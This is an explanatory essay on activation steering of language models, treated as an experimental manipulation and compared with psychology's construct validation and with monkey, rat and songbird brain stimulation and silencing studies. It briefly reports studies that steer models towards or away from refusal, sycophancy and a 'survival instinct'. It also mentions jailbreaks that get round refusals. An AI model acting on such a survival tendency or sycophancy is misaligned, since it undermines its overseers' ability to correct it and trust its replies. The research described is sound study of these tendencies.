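# Activation steering as an experimental manipulation in the psychology of language models

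## What steering does and what makes it an experiment

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it or changing its prompt. Engineers adopted it because a short calculation is enough to make a model more agreeable or more inclined to refuse requests. Researchers also use it as an experiment, much as psychologists use an experimental manipulation. A psychologist who suspects that anger makes people reckless will make some participants angry and measure how recklessly they act. In a steering study, the researcher changes something inside the model that supposedly corresponds to a trait, a belief or a state, and measures the behaviour that ought to follow. Psychologists call such an inner variable a construct, and they infer it rather than observe it directly. Much of the argument over steering experiments is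 about what researchers can infer from a change in behaviour about the construct that supposedly produced it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new text one token at a time. For each token, it looks up a starting list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which works on each token's list separately. Each part computes something from the list and adds the result back, so the list acts as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

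The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which gave steering its simplest form, focuses on GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers each. Each activation is therefore a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Steering depends on the finding that some directions in this space correspond, at least roughly, to properties that people can name. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the properties that researchers have influenced by steering. It also calls steering fragile, because its effects vary with the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model.

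Because the layers only add to the stream, whatever a researcher adds at one layer stays in the total for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

### Building a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on the word "Love" and then on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer each time, and subtracted the second from the first to get the vector. When they added it to the residual stream while the model was completing "I hate you because", the model produced a declaration of love instead of the insult it had produced before. Any prompt causes a lot of activity unrelated to love or hate, and the subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts share. Adding the activation from the positive prompt alone worked less well.

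Before 2023, researchers who steered models mostly found their vectors by optimisation, adjusting a vector step by step until the model gave the desired output. Turner and colleagues instead computed theirs by subtraction. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the model's continuations of a neutral opening sentence contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

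A vector from a single pair of prompts also carries the accidents of that pair. Later in 2023 Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once in the letter that matched its opposite. They took the activation at the answer letter, h⁺ for the matching answer and h⁻ for the other, and computed the mean difference over all N pairs:

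v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The two prompts are nearly identical, so the average should isolate the behaviour, but only if the pairs are well made. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that the activations also clustered by answer letter, A or B, regardless of what the answer meant. If A had marked the behaviour in every pair, the vector would have partly represented the letter A.

They tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models. For "survival instinct" in the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.28 with the vector subtracted, 0.35 with no steering, and 0.63 with the vector added. For sycophancy, the corresponding figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered the probability slightly. The same method, applied to the same model at the same layer, therefore had a strong effect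 on one supposed trait and very little on another.

Mean differences remain the usual starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vectors of 2025 as applying the method to personality traits and automating it, so that producing a trait's vector requires only a plain-language description of the trait. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists newer variants that rescale or rotate activations, or intervene only under certain conditions, but its own experiments still use plain addition.

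### Adding a direction and removing it

Two formulas cover most of the experiments. The first is addition, where h is the activation before the intervention, h' the activation after it, and α the steering strength:

h' = h + αv

The second is directional ablation, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along the chosen direction. Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to a length of one, and h·v̂ is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the results:

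h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

An example with two-number activations shows what each does. Suppose the prompts with some behaviour have an average activation of (4, 5) and the opposite prompts an average of (1, 1). The steering vector is then v = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). On a new prompt, the model's activation is h = (2, 1). The component of h along v̂ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

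Addition with α = 1 gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). The amount along the direction is now 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, so it has risen by 5, the length of v. A negative α shifts the vector in the opposite direction, so α = −1 gives (−1, −3).

Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The component along the direction is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the perpendicular component is unchanged.

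Addition shifts every activation by the same distance, so a prompt that started at 6 along the direction would end at 11, while the one in the example ends at 7. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the steering strength alone does not determine how much of the behaviour the model shows. Ablation sets every activation to zero along the direction, but zero need not be neutral. In the example, the opposite prompts are at 1.4, so ablation takes the model below the usual level for prompts that show none of the behaviour.

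### Layer, position and dose

With either formula, the researcher still has to make choices, starting with which layer to steer. Turner and colleagues tried the wedding vector at all 48 layers of GPT-2-XL. It had an effect at the first layer, worked best at the sixth and weakened after that. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Activations for the behaviours they studied began to separate about a third of the way through the layers, which would explain why steering at very early layers worked poorly.

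Researchers also choose which tokens to intervene on. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the prompt. Researchers choose separately where to record the activations, often at the last token of each example.

The unit of strength causes the most confusion. In the worked example, α = 1 applied to v and α = 5 applied to v̂ are the same intervention. Turner and colleagues describe strengths between 3 and 15 as typical. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used strengths from −5 to 5 to steer models as they summarised articles, and text quality fell substantially beyond 2 in either direction. We can't tell from these numbers which group steered more strongly, because each multiplies a vector of a different length. It is more informative to report the size of the intervention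 relative to how far the activation moves naturally when the prompt changes. The dose-response curve, which plots measured behaviour against strength, is itself evidence, but readers can compare curves from different studies only if the units are stated.

### When a manipulation supports a causal claim

An experimenter who changes something and sees a result still needs to show that the intended thing caused it. The philosopher James Woodward sets out what this requires in an account of causation known as interventionism. On this account, X causes Y if Y would change under a suitable intervention on X, and the main difficulty is defining "suitable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the problem with a barometer and a drug. Barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure drives both, so setting the needle independently of the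 pressure has no effect on storms. For the harder case, suppose that patients recover because they expect a pill to help, while the drug in it does nothing. The experimenter controls who takes the drug and recovery follows, even though the drug does not cause it.

Woodward's conditions rule out both mistakes. An intervention on X must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the pill does. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

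In a steering experiment, X is the construct and Y is the behaviour. One condition is easy to meet, because the researcher fixes α in advance and nothing in the prompt influences that choice. Addition does not meet the requirement of complete control, because the prompt still contributes its own amount (the 2 in the example) on top of the 5 that the researcher supplies. Philosophers call this kind of intervention "soft". Ablation comes closer to complete control because it fixes the amount along the direction regardless of the prompt, although a later layer can write the direction back into the stream.

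Steering has the most trouble meeting the requirement that nothing else should change. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both soft and "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. A steering vector contains everything that differed systematically between the two sets of prompts, including differences the researcher didn't intend. When Braun and colleagues steered the model Qwen 32B towards toxic language, its summaries also became more negative in sentiment, though steering for negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. A researcher who used the toxicity vector to test whether toxicity affects a third behaviour could not tell whether the toxicity or the negative sentiment was responsible for the effect.

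Eronen also argues that psychologists can realistically hold confounding factors fixed only across groups, and that findings about groups do not transfer to individuals. Language models are better subjects in this respect because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt from the same starting point, with and without the steering vector.

The construct may also cover several different things under one name. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) gives the example of impaired concentration, a phrase patients use for going blank, being interrupted by intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. These may well have different causes and effects. If "sycophancy" in a language model also covers several different tendencies, a single vector with that label could change one and miss the others, and a probe or questionnaire with the same label would not reveal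 this.

Psychologists have long known that they ought to validate their manipulations, but they often don't. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, by Chester and Lasko, coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of a leading journal. Researchers had created the great majority for the study at hand, and roughly two fifths rested on face validity alone, meaning that the procedure looked as though it should work. *An untested foundation?*, an article from the news service of Chester and Lasko's university, VCU News, gives the example of an insult meant to produce anger. Researchers should show that it produces anger and not sadness as well. Chester adds in the article that missing evidence does not make a manipulation invalid, but leaves its validity unknown. The same is true of steering vectors that no one has tested.

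The first safeguard is a manipulation check, a separate measurement showing that the intended construct did change. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that a check after a memory exercise may establish only that participants recalled an event involving powerlessness, without showing whether they felt powerless during the experiment. In steering, the check has to draw on something other than the steering vector. A researcher might use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from activations. But if the probe reads along the steering direction, adding the vector will raise its reading by arithmetic, for example from 2 to 7, whether or not anything else in the model has changed.

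Even a good manipulation check doesn't show what else the manipulation changed, so *Making inferential leaps* (2022) urges psychologists to test how specific a manipulation is and to look for evidence against rival explanations. In steering, the basic tool for this is a control direction, a random or scrambled vector applied at a comparable dose to show what any disturbance of that size would do. When an intervention fails, researchers need a positive control, a test in which steering ought to work. Without one, they can't tell whether the behaviour stayed the same because the construct is irrelevant or because the vector had no effect.

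### Sufficient, necessary and normally used

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it (ablation) tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour. A direction can pass either test and fail the other, and each result is established only for the conditions tested.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, encountered this when choosing where to steer. They ranked a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in two ways. For one ranking, they switched off each head and recorded what the model lost, which identifies the heads it depends on. For the other, they inserted into each head the output it would have had on a contrasting prompt and recorded how far this moved the model towards the contrasting response. They then steered the top-ranked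 heads with mean-difference vectors to induce refusals in Qwen-14B. Average success was 0.46 for heads chosen by insertion and 0.27 for those chosen by switching off, hardly better than the 0.25 for random heads. On a task that turned prose into verse, the order reversed, with 0.28 for insertion and 0.36 for switching off, so neither kind of evidence can reliably replace the other.

Neither test establishes that the model normally uses the direction. Adding the direction strongly enough can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses by itself, much as an electric shock can make an arm move without any decision to move it. Ablating the direction can remove a behaviour because the direction carries something that the behaviour merely depends on, such as the ability to follow the question. A behaviour may also survive ablation because the model has a second mechanism for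 it that matters only when the first is gone.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out which conclusions about refusal the evidence can support. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not show whether the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes the rate of refusal, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will hold up against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) already limits its claims in this way. It uses both formulas, adding a refusal direction and projecting it out, and presents the results as tests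 of whether the direction is relevant, while stating explicitly that they do not prove that the direction mediates refusal.

The most direct evidence on normal use comes from Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They began with a task whose right answers they knew, training models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the token for that bit to encode the opposite value, leaving the printed token unchanged. If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited value. It did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits of the same rank in random directions. When they changed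 the next move, the answer changed to match, which shows that the model was computing from the edited value rather than just being pushed towards a particular answer.

Ordinary steering has no such rule to test against. Nobody knows what the next state should be in a model that is being sycophantic or translating from English to Spanish. So Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction on two language tasks, translation in a Llama model and changing verbs from present to past in a Qwen model. They used function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. If a function vector works by recreating the state the model normally reaches when doing the task, then transplanting the natural activation at that layer should also work, and so should a vector of natural size.

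Neither worked. Transplanting the natural activation at one layer achieved less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing the activations at that layer and every later one. The function vectors did change the answers, achieving 54 per cent of that reference effect in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change, respectively. This shows that steering can succeed at doses far outside the range the model produces itself, and without recreating the activation the model would normally have at that layer. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose these two combinations of model and task for how well steering worked in them. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, whereas Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size.

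## Stimulating and silencing brain areas in animals

Long before anyone steered a language model, neuroscientists were changing neural activity to find out what it does. Much of what they have learned about interpreting such experiments comes from the middle temporal area, or MT, a region of visual cortex studied closely in monkeys. More than 90 per cent of MT neurons are selective for direction, meaning that each fires most strongly when something moves in its preferred direction through its receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds. Neurons with roughly the same preferred direction lie together in columns, so a well-placed electrode can excite a group of them at once.

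### Monkeys judging moving dots

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a series of experiments built around one task. A rhesus monkey kept its gaze on a central point while a patch of dots appeared to one side. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest jumped at random. After one or two seconds the dots vanished, two lights came on, and the monkey looked at one of them to report which of two opposite directions it had seen. It got a drink if it was right. The researchers varied the percentage of dots moving together so that performance ranged from near chance to near perfect.

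To choose a site, the experimenters lowered an electrode into MT and recorded from the neurons it passed. They stimulated only where the neurons' preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path. They then placed the dots in the neurons' receptive field and moved them in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microamp pulses, 200 per second, for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier measurements suggested that a current this small directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip, roughly the scale of a column.

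With the current on, the monkeys tended to choose the preferred direction more often. Newsome and colleagues expressed the size of this effect as the change in the dots that would have shifted the monkey's choices equally far. In a logistic regression, the probability of choosing the preferred direction is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bc + ds))

Here c is the percentage of dots moving together, negative if they move in the opposite direction, and s is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. The values of a, b and d come from fitting the formula to the monkey's choices. Each percentage point of dots adds b to the sum in the inner brackets and the current adds d, so the current has the same effect on the monkey's choices as d/b extra percentage points. Newsome and colleagues found a shift of 7.7 points at one site and 20.1 at another.

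The equivalent unit for a steering vector would be the change in the prompt that moved the behaviour equally far.

The current had a statistically significant effect on choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those it shifted choices towards the preferred direction. If it had only disturbed the animals, the shifts should have gone both ways. Two other results suggest that the current acted on the direction signal in particular. In one pass of the electrode, the preferred direction reversed, and stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey in opposite directions. The effect also shrank greatly or disappeared when the researchers placed the dots in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, so the current did not produce a choice regardless of what the monkey was looking at.

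The current could still have acted late, by making one eye movement easier than the other. Newsome and colleagues think this unlikely, because the positions of the lights varied widely from site to site and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) added evidence from response times. They stimulated MT while monkeys answered as soon as they were ready. The current sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed down decisions against it, as one would expect if it had added to the evidence that the monkey was weighing.

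Human patients can describe what, if anything, they feel during stimulation, which researchers can't learn from a monkey's choices. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews patients' reports. Stimulating the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, reliably produces small spots of light in predictable places. Results from higher areas are less consistent, and stimulating a site that responds to faces does not always make a person see a face. In one study, stimulation at two thirds of face-selective sites produced face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted the naming of familiar faces. In another, stimulation through an electrode over a face-selective area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that higher areas may rely on more complex patterns of activity, which a local current cannot easily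 create.

A stronger current spreads further. In people, strong stimulation of primary visual cortex sometimes produces a second spot of light, mirrored across the horizontal midline, perhaps because the current has spread to a neighbouring map of the visual field. In MT, the columns next to the stimulated one respond best to other directions of motion. A current strong enough to reach them would add signals that compete with the intended one, so the bias may not keep growing as the current increases.

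### Electrical and visual signals together

A monkey that can give only two answers can't show how it combines the current with what it sees. A later experiment let monkeys report any direction. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* (Liu and Wang, 2008) describes the task and reports a simulation of it. The dots moved for one second inside a ring, and the monkey then looked at the point on the ring they had been moving towards. On some trials the experimenters also stimulated a site in MT.

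Suppose the dots move at 0° and the stimulated neurons prefer 60°. If the brain averages the two signals, the monkey should report a direction in between, but if the stronger signal wins, it should report either 0° or 60°. The monkeys' reports fitted averaging for a wide range of angles between the two directions, but when the directions were nearly opposite, the signals seemed to compete. The current also changed reports when the motion of the dots was strong and easy to see, so its influence was not limited to when the monkey was unsure.

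Liu and Wang reproduced both patterns in a simulated network of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. At intermediate angles, the network averaged the two signals on some trials and chose one of them on others. The original experiment could not confirm this prediction from neural activity because it collected only behaviour. But the prediction shows how the mean can mislead in any such experiment. If a monkey reports 0° on half the trials and 60° on the other half, its average is 30°, the same as if it had averaged the signals every time.

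DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, asked why so many sites in MT had shown no effect. Many MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction, because they are sensitive to binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. DeAngelis and Newsome measured depth tuning at 102 sites in three monkeys, then stimulated each site during the usual direction task, with the dots at a depth to which the neurons there responded well.

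In two of the monkeys, stimulation tended to have less effect at sites with stronger depth tuning, even though depth was irrelevant to the task. The correlation between depth tuning and the size of the effect was −0.69 in one monkey and −0.52 in the other. At one site with weak depth tuning, the current had the same effect as a 38.7-percentage-point change in the share of dots moving together, while at another with strong depth tuning it had no significant effect. The depth-tuned sites did not seem to carry worse information about direction, since 571 separate recordings showed no significant relation between depth tuning and direction tuning. The monkeys apparently made little use of the good direction signals at these sites.

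The third monkey did use them. Its correlation was −0.025, and stimulation often worked at depth-tuned sites. This monkey was also better at the task, needing about 16 per cent of the dots to move together to reach threshold, compared with about 22 per cent for the others. DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that the animals used different strategies, and that the third benefited from drawing on more neurons. A researcher who had stimulated only depth-tuned sites in the first two monkeys might have concluded that MT's direction signals play no part in judging direction.

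### Silencing an area that tracks decisions

Researchers remove a group of neurons or switch them off to find out whether an animal needs them. Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed a small part of MT on one side of the brain, and the next day the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge direction. The damage affected only the opposite half of the visual field, which that side of the brain serves, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stripes normally. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side and improved but never fully recovered.

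Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which had seemed to be where the decision forms. While a monkey watches the dots, the firing of many LIP neurons ramps up or down, faster when the motion is stronger, as though they were adding up evidence. LIP neurons also predict choices better than MT neurons do, as measured by choice probability, the usual metric. For two trials with the same stimulus, one ending in the choice the neuron favours and one in the other, choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on the first, so 0.5 means that its activity does not predict the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

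Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Across 21 sessions, silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and did not bias the monkeys towards either side. The monkeys seemed able to do without LIP, even though its activity best predicted their decisions.

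Two checks make this null result informative. Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing. As a positive control, the monkeys also did a task in each session in which they could look at either of two remembered targets. After the injection into LIP, they chose the target on the side opposite the injection 8.9 per cent less often on average, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate.

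By contrast, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) had reported in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* that stimulating LIP made monkeys judging moving dots more likely to choose the target that the stimulated neurons represented. Katz and colleagues reply that a current can travel along nerve fibres and excite connected areas, so the bias need not have arisen in LIP. They suggest that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from elsewhere, or a by-product of long training.

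Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, have since shown that a signal of this kind can exist without driving behaviour. They injected muscimol into MT in two monkeys and into V4, an area involved in recognising form, in two others. Performance fell, as expected. The drug stopped the local neurons from firing, but the electrodes still picked up slower voltage changes, known as local field potentials, which partly reflect input from other areas. Local field potentials between 30 and 70 cycles per second still predicted the monkeys' choices, with an average choice probability of 0.526 before the injection and 0.521 after it. Since the local neurons could no longer send signals onward, this activity could not have influenced the choice through them.

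At higher frequencies, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that the high-frequency signal contributes to decisions. This evidence is weaker, because activity at these frequencies closely follows local firing and might change once firing stops, whether or not it contributes to decisions. The researchers also trained a probe to identify the stimulus from the high-frequency signal. The probe was about as accurate after the injection as before, so information about the stimulus was still present even though the tissue could no longer influence the choice.

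### Compensation

Another possible explanation for the null result in LIP is that other areas took over. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, so that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere would help less, and performance still did not clearly change.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, repeated the test in four monkeys with two changes. They mapped the relevant neurons before silencing about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, and they followed the effect from trial to trial. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four showed a clear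 bias against the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions that began with a significant bias, they chose correctly on about 60 per cent of trials when that target was the correct one, and on 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was.

The bias then faded, and in most sessions it had nearly disappeared by 500 trials. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The neurons stayed silent throughout. When offered a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still preferred the one on the unaffected side, so they had recovered at the task but still neglected the affected side in other situations.

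Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies silenced too few neurons, which would have made the effect small from the start and easier to compensate for. The studies did silence different volumes of tissue, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement, and the displays differed too. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Katz and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity, and the main effect in Jeurissen's monkeys was a bias, with inconsistent changes in sensitivity. Such a bias could arise if LIP helps to set the relative value of the two targets but is not where the brain adds up the evidence about motion. The later experiment makes it hard to maintain that LIP has no part in these decisions, but it does not establish what that part is.

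If silencing an area leaves a behaviour unchanged, that doesn't prove the area normally plays no part in it. As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity". An area may normally contribute to a behaviour, yet the animal may be able to manage without it within an hour of its loss.

### Suppressing neurons with light

Muscimol takes minutes to act and lasts for hours, which gives the brain time to adjust. Optogenetics is much faster. Researchers use a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, which they can then control with light from an optical fibre. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a protein called Jaws, which pumps chloride into the neuron under red light, making it less likely to fire. They paired the gene with a genetic switch that is active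 mainly in excitatory neurons. In tissue from another monkey, about 9 per cent of the cells containing Jaws carried a marker of inhibitory neurons, so the targeting was good but imperfect.

They kept the light weak so that it suppressed only neurons at most 300 to 500 micrometres from the fibre, and switched it on for a random half of the trials. The two monkeys judged whether dots were moving left or right. On some trials, the monkeys could also choose a third target that gave a small but certain reward. An unsure monkey does better to take this reward, so the choice served as a measure of confidence.

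Suppressing a column biased choices away from its preferred direction, as expected from the opposite effect of exciting it. The effect was modest and depended on the dose. When the light reduced local firing by more than about 45 per cent, choices shifted by the equivalent of a 2.1-percentage-point change in the share of dots moving together, and confidence shifted by 2.9 points in the same direction. To check whether natural variation in firing could account for this, Fetsch and colleagues sorted trials without light by how much the neurons fired. When firing was equally low on those trials, the shifts were much smaller.

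The effect also disappeared with time. In the ten longest sessions, the light shifted choices by 3.5 points during the first 500 trials and by 0.7 afterwards, although it still suppressed the neurons at least as much. The effect also changed within single trials. Early in a session, the light shifted choices by 4.7 points when the dots appeared for less than about 350 milliseconds, and by 0.6, indistinguishable from zero, when they stayed longer. Short and long trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not have prepared for either.

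Learning from lost rewards doesn't explain the slower change, because the monkeys earned about 4 per cent more on trials with the light on. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and rely on other sources instead, at first only after a few hundred milliseconds and eventually from the start of the trial. They also reanalysed earlier data from one of the same monkeys and found that the effects of electrical stimulation stayed stable throughout a session. Brains may therefore compensate more easily for missing activity than for added activity, though the two experiments also differed in method, one using light and the other current.

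### Disturbances downstream

Compensation can hide the contribution of an area that matters, but temporarily silencing an area can also make it seem necessary when it isn't. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how one laboratory discovered this by accident. Its researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, and found that they could no longer do it after a muscimol injection into motor cortex. During one injection the researchers damaged a rat's brain, so they decided to destroy that part of its motor cortex completely. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat could still press the lever correctly.

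*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) investigated the discrepancy. The rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each had developed its own precise sequence of movements to do this. Silencing motor cortex with muscimol severely disrupted these movements in all five rats tested, but rats with permanent damage to a much larger area performed normally when tested days later. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even at levels too weak to move a resting rat.

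To see why, the researchers turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs broke down until they resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without a working HVC. The same dose just above Nif had no such effect. But birds with permanent damage to Nif sang much as before when they resumed singing two days after the damage.

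To see what had happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side, succeeding in 4 of 11 birds. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the songs had returned to normal, and so had the pattern of HVC activity during singing. The more of Nif the researchers had destroyed, the greater the initial disturbance in HVC. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own excitability after losing input restored the song in much the same way.

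Otchy and colleagues conclude that HVC needs Nif's input to keep working from moment to moment, but not for information about how the song goes. They call this role permissive, as opposed to instructive, where an area supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires. Suddenly losing either kind of input can abolish a behaviour. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Scientist that people could have suspected such effects at a distance but nobody had demonstrated them so explicitly (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*).

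This also complicates the lesion results. When an animal recovers, other areas may have taken over the lost function, or the area may never have performed it and the rest of the brain has simply recovered from the disruption. Otchy and colleagues could favour the second explanation because their animals recovered without practising. The monkey that recovered from a small MT lesion had practised every day, so its recovery fits either explanation. The lasting deficit in the monkey that lost all of MT on one side is better evidence that MT contributes something the rest of the brain can't fully replace.

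### How far the comparison with language models goes

In a steering experiment, too, the information a researcher can read may differ from the information the subject uses. LIP's activity predicted choices, but silencing LIP did not disrupt them, and two of DeAngelis and Newsome's monkeys made little use of good direction signals. Researchers have since found a similar mismatch in a language model, where altering a representation they could read had no detectable effect on choices.

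Models are much easier to study than brains in one respect, because researchers can rerun a model exactly and read every activation as it runs. Neuroscientists have to mix stimulated and normal trials and compare averages, or compare sessions on different days. Otchy and colleagues had to operate on 11 birds to get four usable records of what happened downstream. In a model, researchers can record the same information for every later layer using some extra storage.

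But researchers can't wait for a model to recover as they can with a bird. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change while it runs, so it can't gradually learn to do without a direction over 500 trials or readjust overnight. It can compensate only within a single run, as some models do when they correct course while researchers are still steering them. If ablating a direction disrupts the later layers in the way that silencing Nif disrupted HVC, it will do so in the same way on every run. A researcher who sees a behaviour disappear reliably could then mistake a permissive role for an instructive one, and repeating the experiment would not reveal the error.

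The manipulations also differ in what they affect. Newsome and colleagues excited neurons within a fraction of a millimetre of an electrode, and Fetsch and colleagues suppressed mainly excitatory cells. A steering vector acts on a whole layer at once, and a transformer has no cell types to target. Transformers also have no known counterpart to MT's columns, in which a neuron's physical position indicates what it responds to. When Newsome and colleagues moved their electrode a quarter of a millimetre, the bias could reverse, which showed that the location mattered. A steering vector has no neighbouring site to test, so researchers have to rely on control directions instead.

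## Personality traits: how behaviour changes with steering strength

Psychologists treat personality traits as matters of degree. Their most widely used scheme, the Big Five, scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious or upset). If a steering vector for extraversion changes something comparable in a language model, increasing the steering strength should make the model's behaviour more extraverted, at least up to a point. A dose-response curve, which plots behaviour against steering strength, shows whether this happens and where the effect starts, levels off or breaks down.

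### Measuring the Big Five at increasing doses

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measured such curves in open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, they generated 500 short first-person statements typical of someone high in it and 500 typical of someone low in it. They fed these to each model as its own replies to "Tell me about yourself", averaged the activations for each set, and took half the difference between the two averages:

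v = (μ_high − μ_low) / 2

Halving the difference between the two averages gives a vector that reaches from their midpoint to one of them. Steering strength can then be measured in multiples of this distance, which Blas and colleagues call a centroid unit. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the averages were 5 apart, so one centroid unit would be 2.5. This unit is useful because layers differ in scale, and a fixed step that suits one layer may be so small in another that the best setting is tens of thousands of steps away.

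At every layer, the researchers changed the strength one unit at a time and gave the model two tests at each step. One was a standard 120-item Big Five questionnaire, which the model answered with a letter from A to E. In the other, the model described in its own words what it would do in various situations, such as one where children are throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. The researchers stopped the sweep when these written answers became less fluent, for instance when average fluency fell below 95 per cent of its unsteered level. Earlier studies had often tried only a few strengths chosen in advance, so they could have missed the best one.

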